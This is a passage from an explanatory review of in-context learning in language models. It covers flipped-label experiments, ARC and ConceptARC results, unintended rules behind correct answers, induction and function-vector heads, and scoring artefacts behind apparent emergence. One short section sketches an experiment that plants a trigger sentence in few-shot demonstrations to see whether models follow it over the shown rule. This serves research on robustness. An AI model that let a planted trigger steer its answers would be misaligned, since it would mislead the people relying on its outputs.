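Larger models may sometimes give the prompt less weight than smaller ones do. When prompts with an instruction but no demonstrations gave a familiar symbol a new meaning, for example by setting π to 462, PaLM's accuracy fell from 71.5% in the smallest model to 44.1% in the largest. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models rely more on their training in such cases, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found with flipped labels. With one demonstration, accuracy was between 64.8% and 69.1% at every size, so an example helped the largest model use the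 new meaning.

In-context examples can also reduce the effect of misleading features. In one task from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), reasoning models predicted grades from data that included irrelevant features. Without examples, the Claude models' predictions got worse with longer reasoning. Adding examples removed this decline in all the Claude models and in OpenAI's o3, but not in o3-mini. The experiment varied reasoning length rather than model size. Its examples also counteracted the misleading features rather than introducing them, so it doesn't show whether newer models would resist a trigger planted in their examples.

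Training can change how much a model relies on misleading cues without any change in its size. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 80 million parameters to tell waterbirds from landbirds using labelled examples. Most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. With the usual training, the transformers did worse on birds shown against the less common background for their type. Training them on queries whose background did not predict the label made them much more robust when the background was easy to detect.

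### Learning or distraction

Wei and colleagues count following flipped labels as learning, while Shi and colleagues treat the labels as noise and count the same behaviour as a lack of robustness. Accuracy against the ordinary labels falls in either case, so it cannot show which interpretation is right.

The share of flipped labels helps somewhat in distinguishing distraction from learning. If all 16 demonstrations are flipped, a good learner should adopt the reversed rule, but if only four are, it should treat them as mistakes. In the earlier Bayesian example, where each label is eight times as probable under the task it fits, 12 ordinary labels and four flipped ones favour the ordinary task by 8⁸ to 1, or about 17 million to one. A large loss of accuracy would therefore be better evidence of distraction with four flipped labels than with 16.

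A stronger test would put a flipped rule and a trigger in the same prompt. Every favourable review would be labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A trigger sentence would appear in six of the eight demonstrations labelled "positive" and two of the eight labelled "negative", so only the flipped rule would explain every label. Four kinds of test item would then show what a model was following.

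| Test item | Answer from the flipped rule | Answer from the trigger | Answer from the ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, with trigger | negative | positive | positive |
| Favourable, without trigger | negative | negative | positive |
| Unfavourable, with trigger | positive | positive | negative |
| Unfavourable, without trigger | positive | negative | negative |

The models should differ in size but share the same training data. If size improves learning, answers should shift from the last column towards the first as models get larger, and adding the trigger to a test item should make little difference. If size makes models more responsive to everything in the prompt, the trigger's effect should also grow with size, even though four of the demonstrations contradict it.

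## Whether a correct answer shows that the intended rule was found

When there are only two possible labels, a model that follows the wrong rule will often give the right answer by luck. Luck matters much less when the answer is a whole picture, as in the grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. AI systems now solve most of these puzzles. But when researchers asked models for the rule as well as the answer, a sizeable share of the correct answers came with a rule the puzzles' designers had not intended.

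### ARC puzzles and current scores

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by removing the top and bottom objects. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use up to ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend on basic ideas that people share, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. Language models usually receive each grid as rows of digits that stand for colours (0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red), so a puzzle becomes an ordinary few-shot prompt.

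Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that the best entry in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles. A preview version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, then reached 88% on a different hidden set. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set. These original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format, while ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a model into interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal.

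In the latest results, released on 4 December 2026, the winning system solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams also passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the organisers' standard software, at 81.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that software and 100% with an adapter that carries its reasoning over from one move to the next.

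ARC-AGI-2 scores reflect the whole system as much as the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs for a puzzle, and another step revises their answers. Testing a program on the demonstrations removes rules that don't fit them, but it can't remove an unintended rule that fits them.

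### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, such as a test score, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Performance can overstate or understate competence. A moderator's model that looks for the word "kill" may score well without being able to recognise threats. The opposite happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which at first did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that its score tripled when its developers let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

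An earlier dispute over GPT-3 concerned the same distinction. In a letter-string analogy, a solver might be shown "abc" changing to "abd" and asked to change "ijk" in the same way, giving "ijl". As Beger and colleagues summarise the dispute, Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 matched human accuracy on such problems. Other researchers, including Lewis and Mitchell, then found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on altered versions that people found no harder.

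### Rules judged by hand

Beger and colleagues tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles in the ARC format. Each puzzle centres on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The researchers count the 160 puzzles, which have three test grids each, as 480 tasks. The models had to return an answer grid and a rule in plain language. The human answers came from an earlier study whose participants also wrote down their rules.

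On accuracy alone, the best model, o3, did better than the human participants. With text input and medium reasoning effort, it got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it captured the designers' idea, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. When four judges separately classified the same 192 rules, each pair agreed on 84.8% of them on average. The table shows the results for text input when the models could run Python code. The last four columns break down the correct grids, in per cent, by the kind of rule given with them.

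| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Humans | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids, and 19% of Claude's, were therefore based on an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Without Python, o3's share was about 32%.

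Accuracy was also a poor guide to which model found the intended rule most often. Claude's accuracy was 20.6 percentage points lower than o3's, but Claude more often stated the intended rule and then produced the wrong grid. When those cases are included, the published percentages imply that o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule on a little over 57% of the tasks, and Gemini on 46%. Answers in the wrong format explain only about four points of the accuracy gap between o3 and Claude.

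Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the rule the model gave with it, and it did in more than 90% of cases. That makes the rules reasonable evidence of how a model reached its answers, but not proof, because it could have found a grid in some other way and then stated a rule that fit. A model's rule for a given puzzle can also change between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, the overall percentages stayed about the same, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

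### An unintended rule, step by step

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of colours, coded as numbers, and the answer is the middle colour. o3 gave this rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them from lowest to highest and return the second, or the only one if there was just one. Claude's rule also fits the demonstrations and produced the right answer on the test. These made-up rows show how the two rules can give the same answer on some inputs and different answers on others.

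| Row of colours | As the model sees it | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, red, yellow | 1 2 4 | red | red |
| green, green, blue, green, green | 3 3 1 3 3 | blue | blue |
| red, blue, yellow | 2 1 4 | blue | red |

In the first row, every number appears once, and the second-lowest happens to be in the middle. In the second row, 1 appears least often, so it is the only candidate. The third row has the same colours as the first in a different order. The middle colour is now blue, but Claude's rule still returns red because it doesn't use position. The rule also depends on the digits, which only label the colours, so renumbering the colours could change the answer without changing the picture. But Beger and colleagues do not call such rules wrong, since they fit the demonstrations.

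A preliminary test suggests that newer models also depend on the digits. The researchers replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23.0% to 15.1% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles' rules had not changed, so a solver that treated the digits as arbitrary names should have done equally well. But the fall doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was using arithmetic shortcuts, because it may have had more practice at reading grids written in digits.

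### Right rules with wrong grids

When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule, because they stated the rule more often than they produced the correct grid. The table gives both as a percentage of all 480 tasks, again with Python available.

| Model | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 23.5 |
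| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

Without Python, the difference was larger for o3. It got only 5.6% of the grids right but, judging by the published figures, stated the intended rule on about 30% of the tasks. Many mistakes came from misreading the image. The models got the grid size wrong, put objects slightly out of place or matched colours to the wrong digits. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Judging these models by their grids would underestimate how often they found the intended rule.

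### How far the comparison with people goes

The human participants saw pictures, while the models got their best results from digits. People who saw only digits might also have started sorting and counting them, but nobody has tested this. The difference in format could also explain why people more often described rules in terms of objects and shapes, and models in terms of cells, rows and values. But it probably doesn't explain all of the gap between people and models. When o3 worked from images, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, though some of those rules may have resulted from misreading the picture.

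The unclassified human rules are a more serious problem. Nearly 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to judge. Leaving them out raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost as high as o3's. That is unlikely, but the possibility makes the size of the gap between people and models uncertain. The earlier study also collected no rules for people's wrong grids, so it can't show how often people understood a puzzle but made a mistake in the grid.

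Beger and colleagues did not repeat the rule judgements with newer models. They also did not compare models of known and different sizes, so their results show that accuracy can mislead, but not whether larger models find the intended rule more often.

### Using one rule in several ways

A different kind of test provides some evidence about newer models. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had five models use the rule from each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles in five ways besides the usual one. The models had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to a possible input.

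GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved between 84% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. Gemini passed all five of the other tests on about 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since a model that passed each of five independent tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers give no human scores on the five tests, so it isn't clear how well a person who understood the rules would do.

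Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 by the usual measure (63.4% against 72.9%) but passed all five tests more often (38.6% against 20.6%). Arithmetic alone can't explain this reversal. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell also conclude that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another test on the same puzzle wrong, its program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. This figure is low mostly because a correct program will normally disagree with a wrong answer. The fact that models with a correct program made such mistakes is more informative. But each test was a separate conversation, so a model had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different one.

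### Ten tests for each rule

Another way to check whether a model found the intended rule is to test it on more grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator for ConceptARC-style puzzles and used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten tests. On average, the language models solved 54.4% of the original ConceptARC tests and 31.2% of the new ones. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the models may have scored higher on them because they saw them in training. The new puzzles may also be harder.

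The models all reasoned before answering. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, for the three families with two sizes.

| Family | Smaller model | Accuracy | Larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 32.9 | 27B | 63.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 28.1 | 120B | 45.4 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 4.0 | 32B | 10.5 |

In all three families, the larger model did better on every one of the 16 concepts, although the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did much better than the older 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The gains within families fit the claim that larger models are better at abstracting patterns. However, Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids, so the gains could also come from larger models making fewer mistakes when they apply a rule.

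Even the best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was inconsistent. It solved at least one of the ten tests on 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23.2%, so on 70% of the puzzles it got some tests right and others wrong. If it had passed every test when it found the rule and failed every test when it didn't, both figures would have matched its average accuracy of 63.5%.

Ten tests are a stricter check than one because an unintended rule must produce the right grid on all ten. If it does so with probability q on each test, independently, it passes n tests with probability qⁿ.

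| Chance of the right grid on each test | Passes one test | Passes three | Passes ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 85.7% | 59.9% |

The first row resembles a real case Beger and colleagues describe. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the only plausible answers had a cyan line at the top or on the right. o3's rule left out what determined the line's position, so it would give the correct answer about half the time. The rule would often pass a single test, but it would almost certainly fail at least one of ten.

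The last row also applies to a model that has found the intended rule but makes a mistake on one grid in 20. Such a model would fail at least one of the ten tests about 40% of the time, so passing all ten is stronger evidence that a model found the rule than failing one is evidence that it didn't.

Faulty puzzles probably explain little of the low success rate. Mondorf and colleagues checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. On 68.9% of the puzzles, each of the ten tests was solved by at least one model. The number of demonstrations may matter more. A small network with about 18 million parameters, trained by updating its weights on three demonstrations per puzzle, solved 17.6% of the tests. With 24 demonstrations per puzzle, it solved 77.4% of the tests, and all ten on 58.3% of the puzzles. No language model did as well, but the language models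 had only three demonstrations per puzzle.

More tests help distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut only if they include cases where the two give different answers. In a ConceptARC puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the bottom shape by how little of its surrounding box it filled. Beger and colleagues note that this rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. The ten tests in ConceptARC-100 come from the same generator as the demonstrations, so a shortcut that works on everything the generator produces would pass all ten.

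## What happens inside small and large models

When tests can't expose a shortcut, researchers can look at how a model computes its answers. The language models in this section are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads that move information between positions in the text. If small models only match surface features while larger ones abstract, heads that match repeated words should contribute most to the answers of small models, and heads that carry more general information should matter more as models grow.

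### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Suppose a model has to predict the next token after "blue hib red blue". At the second "blue", the induction head attends to "hib", because "hib" came after the first "blue", and makes "hib" a more probable prediction.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "hib" also contains information about "blue". The induction head matches the current "blue" with that information and copies "hib". The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but the principle is the same.

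In this basic form, an induction head only matches surface features. It works equally well on meaningless tokens, and it has nothing to copy if the query shares no tokens with the demonstrations. Some researchers have suggested that induction heads may also match more loosely and abstractly.

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a string of random tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that goes from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores of 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. The lowest score came from a model with 70 million parameters and the highest from one with 160 million, so even very small models have strong induction heads.

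How a model is built also affects how it learns in context. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), models relied more on induction heads if they were grown during training by duplicating layers or if they ran the same layers repeatedly.

### Function vectors

A function vector is a compact internal representation of a task. For example, if a prompt contains the pairs "hot → cold" and "tall → short", followed by "early →", certain attention heads produce a vector that represents "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the model's internal activity can make it give opposites even when the prompt contains no example pairs.

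Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored how much each head contributes to such signals. They first averaged a head's output over many normal prompts for a task t, which gives ā_t. They then shuffled the labels in other prompts for the same task, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". Finally, they ran the model on each shuffled prompt p̃ with and without the head's output replaced by ā_t. Replacing part of a model's internal activity in this way is called patching. If y is the correct answer, the head's score is

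score = P(y | p̃, with ā_t patched in) − P(y | p̃)

If patching raises the probability of "late" from 5% to 20%, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks, with ten pairs per prompt.

A high score means the head's average output carries information about the task that the shuffled pairs don't give. Because the average covers prompts with different words, it can't depend much on any one prompt's words. But a function vector only helps if the rest of the model can already do the task, so these heads are at least as consistent with the view that demonstrations trigger tasks the model already knows as with the view that models learn new ones.

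### Which heads matter as models grow

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were from Pythia, a family built for comparing models of different sizes. In each model, they classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. However, function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function vector score.

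To test which heads mattered, the researchers replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with their averages across tasks, so those heads could no longer respond to the particular prompt. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten demonstrations each. Accuracy fell most when they replaced the outputs of function vector heads, less for induction heads, and least for random heads.

Some of the damage from removing induction heads could have come from heads that were also function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, this time leaving in place any head in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy little more than removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size.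 In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

This is the most direct evidence that models of different sizes use different mechanisms to answer few-shot prompts. However, the function vector scores showed no clear trend with size. They were very low in the smallest Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that those two models scored highest because their attention heads are unusually wide for their size.

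The study also didn't measure how abstract the heads' computations were. Function vector heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads, and they emerge later in training, at around step 16,000 of 143,000 compared with step 1,000. Many of them start out with high induction scores, which fall as their function vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt speculate from this that function vector heads do something more complex or abstract.

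Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, came to a different conclusion about induction heads. When they removed a small number of these heads from Llama 3 8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near chance, and the models lost most of the benefit of demonstrations on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt think earlier studies of this kind attributed to induction heads the effects of heads that also carry function vectors. They may be right, but they tested only language tasks and models with at most 7 billion parameters, so their results don't rule out a larger role for induction heads in abstract pattern tasks.

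The answer also depends on how researchers define in-context learning. Some earlier work measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference shrank as the models got larger.

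### Three stages for an abstract pattern

Yang and colleagues looked for abstraction more directly, using the ABA and ABB patterns described earlier. One prompt had the examples "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe". The answer is "ks", but neither "ks" nor "ixe" appears in the examples, so an ordinary induction head has no earlier occurrence to find. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers identified three groups of heads that work in sequence to solve the problem.

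| Stage | Heads | Step in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Symbol abstraction heads | The third token of each example repeats the first, so it becomes the variable A |
| Middle layers | Symbolic induction heads | Both examples end in A, so the next variable should be A |
| Late layers | Retrieval heads | In the unfinished example, A stands for "ks", so the answer is "ks" |

To find heads that carry the variables, Yang and colleagues compared prompts such as "iac ilege iac" and "ilege iac iac". Both end in "iac", but it plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. Patching a head's output from one prompt into the other should change the answer only if the head carries the token's role and not just the token itself. Relatively few heads had this effect. Removing the highest-scoring heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing the lowest-scoring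 heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost every head was gone.

The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs kept some information about the particular tokens. Even so, a simple classifier used these outputs to identify which of the two patterns a prompt followed, with more than 98% accuracy on tokens that were not in its training data.

The middle-stage heads overlap with the function vector heads. Middle-stage scores have a correlation of 0.86 with function vector scores, compared with 0.11 with ordinary induction scores. This gives some support to Yin and Steinhardt's speculation, since the function vector heads do carry an abstract variable on this task.

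Yang and colleagues then repeated the analysis on 12 more models. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, had all three kinds of heads and were nearly perfect when given ten examples. The four GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The researchers suggest that the mechanism may emerge only when the model or its training data is large enough.

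Model size alone can't explain the difference. The largest GPT-2 is almost as big as the smallest Gemma 2, but dates from 2019. The transformers that Li and Webb trained only on these patterns had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, and they developed symbol abstraction heads when the training data was varied. A simpler network with 17 million parameters and no attention heads also learned to represent the pattern in all five training runs. A network that small can evidently represent an abstract pattern if it has little else to learn.

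Li and Webb's transformers applied the pattern without the other two stages. They gradually transformed their internal representations of the query's two tokens until the right one was in position to become the answer. Two transformers can therefore solve the same abstract problem using partly different mechanisms.

### A working circuit behind wrong answers

A model may have all three stages and still get most of the answers wrong. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tracked the stages in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B as the number of demonstrations increased. With one demonstration of the ABA pattern, Gemma was right only 17% of the time, though all three stages were already detectable. In all three models, most of the leading heads stayed the same or swapped places with closely ranked heads as demonstrations were added. In Gemma, the effect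 of individual heads grew up to eightfold from one demonstration to ten.

Wessel then recorded the outputs of these heads on prompts with ten demonstrations and patched them into prompts with one or none. The table shows percentage accuracy on the ABA pattern, with 200 prompts for each value.

| Model | Demonstrations | No patching | Circuit heads patched | Random heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
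| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 1.0 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 16.5 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1 | 27.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 2.5 | 72.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 59.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 |

The same two-token prompt led to a different answer depending on whether the patched outputs came from ABA or ABB prompts. This result is more useful than the low scores without demonstrations, which are not really failures because two tokens alone don't indicate any pattern.

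Some of the improvement may come from carrying over the answer, because the two prompts ended with the same tokens. Patching the retrieval heads alone raised Gemma's accuracy with one demonstration to 67%. To rule out carried-over answers, Wessel patched only the middle-stage heads and used prompts with the same pattern but entirely different tokens, so any gain had to come from the pattern. Accuracy with one demonstration still rose from 16.5% to 54% in Gemma, from 27% to 56% in Qwen, and from 59.5% to 83% in Llama.

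In Llama, the largest of the three models, outputs from prompts with different tokens worked as well as those from prompts with the same tokens. In the other two, outputs from prompts with different tokens worked less well, which suggests that these models represent the pattern less abstractly. But the 4-billion-parameter Qwen lost more of the benefit when the tokens differed than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma did, so there is no steady trend with size.

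Wessel also built function vectors for the two patterns and added them to Gemma's activity on prompts without demonstrations. This raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when the retrieval heads were disabled. Wessel had to scale the vector to 25 times its natural strength, because accuracy reached only 2% without scaling.

Wessel concludes that demonstrations strengthen a computation already available in the model's weights. If so, a model can follow an abstract pattern by recognising a task it already knows, because that task can itself be abstract. A small model's low score also doesn't show that it lacks the computation. Gemma reached 93% with four demonstrations and 99% with ten, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama needed only two to reach 95%. On this task, the main difference may be that the larger model needs fewer examples to get the same kind of circuit working.

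### Inferring a hidden change of rule

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, compared a wider range of model sizes on a task with a hidden rule. The model receives one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers "left" or "right", and then receives the correct answer. From time to time, all four correct answers reverse without warning. A model that has stored each word's answer separately must relearn them one by one. A model that infers the reversal can get "teq" wrong and then get "baf" right at the first attempt.

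The researchers ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after the one that revealed the change. The share of sessions showing inference rose with model size (rank correlation 0.89). Each session had only 10 to 16 blocks of trials between changes, so each classification is based on roughly a dozen answers.

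People showed inference more often than the models, but the comparison favours people. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of 58 human sessions for failing to reach 80% accuracy, while a model's session only had to be better than chance before the changes.

To see how the models represented the rule, Zeng and Wang treated the internal activity at each step as a point in a high-dimensional space. For each word, they drew an arrow from its point under one rule to its point under the other. If the four arrows are parallel, the model represents the change of rule in the same way for every word. They measured this by the average cosine similarity of the arrows, which is 1 for parallel arrows and 0 for arrows at right angles.

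The average score was 0.495 in sessions with inference and 0.407 in those without. In another test, a classifier learned to identify the current rule from the model's activity on two of the words and was then tested on the other two. It was right 85.0% of the time in sessions with inference and 75.4% in the rest. The word itself could be identified about 99% of the time in both groups, so successful models kept the surface features but represented the rule more separately from them.

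The link between this geometry and size is weaker than the link between behaviour and size. After a model had read the current word, both the parallelism of the arrows and the classifier's ability to generalise tended to rise with size, but with only 11 models, neither trend was statistically significant. The rise in parallelism with size was statistically significant before the word appeared. The comparison between successful and unsuccessful sessions pools all the models, and larger models account for more of the successes, so it partly compares large models with small ones.

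Zeng and Wang's training experiments avoid that problem by keeping each model's size fixed. Fine-tuning on similar sequences raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and made the arrows more parallel. Training the models only to make such arrows parallel, not to predict the answers, raised the share to 43.2%, which suggests that the geometry helps produce the inference. But the training used the true hidden rule to decide which points to compare, and ordinary text would not give the models that information.

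### Having abstract machinery and using it

These experiments show that some models compute with abstract variables, but the tasks can hardly be solved any other way. In the moderator's prompt, by contrast, looking for the word "kill" and recognising threats both fit the examples, and a model could have the mechanism for either. Minegishi and colleagues found attention heads that supported competing answers, but their task used images.

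The heads a model uses also vary between tasks. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages when the 70-billion-parameter Llama solved analogies between letter strings and between words, but the heads that mattered for word analogies had little in common with those for the other tasks, and some of the correlations were negative. Wessel found that Gemma used the same leading heads for letter strings and ABA patterns in the last two stages, but different ones in the first. A model that handles one abstract pattern well may therefore not use the same heads to label a comment.

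Most of the models are also far smaller than current frontier models. Yin and Steinhardt's largest had 7 billion parameters and Wessel's had 8 billion. Yang et al. and Zeng and Wang both studied models with 72 billion parameters, which is still less than half the size of GPT-3. Outside researchers generally can't use patching on the leading commercial models because they don't have access to the models' internal activity.

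## Whether model size is the cause

In many comparisons between small and large models, the larger model also had more training text, different tuning or a later design. Even among models that differ only in size, the scoring method and the number of examples in the prompt can make the gap between them look wider or narrower than it is.

### How scoring can produce a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If only large models abstract patterns, that ability is emergent in this sense. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how researchers score the answers.

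Suppose an answer has L tokens and earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

Loss per token, −log p, usually falls smoothly as models grow. The table shows five hypothetical models on a task with ten-token answers, each with half the loss of the one before.

| Model | Chance that a token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
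|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| B | 71% | 3.1% | 2.9 |
| C | 84% | 17.7% | 1.6 |
| D | 92% | 42.0% | 0.8 |
| E (largest) | 96% | 64.8% | 0.4 |

From A to B, the chance of getting a token right rises by 21 points, but the score rises by only three. From C to D, that chance rises by eight points and the score rises by 24. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the ability appears at model C, although the models improve steadily from A to D.

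Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in four models of the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition. Accuracy seemed to jump with size when the answers had four or five digits, while the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under just two scoring methods, exact matching and multiple choice.

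The ARC puzzles are an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring. If a model has an independent 99% chance of getting each cell of a 100-cell grid right, it gets the whole grid right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, it gets the whole grid right 90% of the time. Small gains in reliability may therefore explain much of larger models' higher scores on such puzzles.

### Whether this applies to two-label tasks

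A label such as "keep" or "remove" is usually a single token, so errors don't multiply in this way. But accuracy still has a threshold. A model gets full credit if it gives the right label a probability of 51% and none if it gives 49%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore count multiple-choice accuracy as a discontinuous measure. As a smooth alternative, they use the Brier score, which for two labels is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the right label. When they rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown emergent abilities, the jumps disappeared.

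Flipped labels show how large the effect could be. The next table assumes that the probability a model gives to the flipped label is normally distributed across items, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

| Average probability of the flipped label | Answers that follow the flip | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 16% | 0.37 |
| 48% | 42% | 0.28 |
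| 55% | 69% | 0.21 |
| 65% | 93% | 0.13 |

The average probability rises by 35 points, but the share of answers that follow the flip rises by 91. The underlying change might therefore be gradual, even if small models seem unable to override their priors and large ones can. This fits the results of Kossen and colleagues, who measured probabilities and found that small models also responded to flipped labels.

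Small test sets add to the problem. Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiments used 100 items per dataset, and with so few items, a model whose true accuracy is 55% is hard to distinguish from one that is guessing.

A scoring threshold can exaggerate a difference between models, but it can't produce one where their probabilities are the same. The smooth curves in Schaeffer and colleagues' results still rise with model size. Their argument about scoring counts against a sudden change at a particular size, but it leaves open whether larger models are better at inferring rules.

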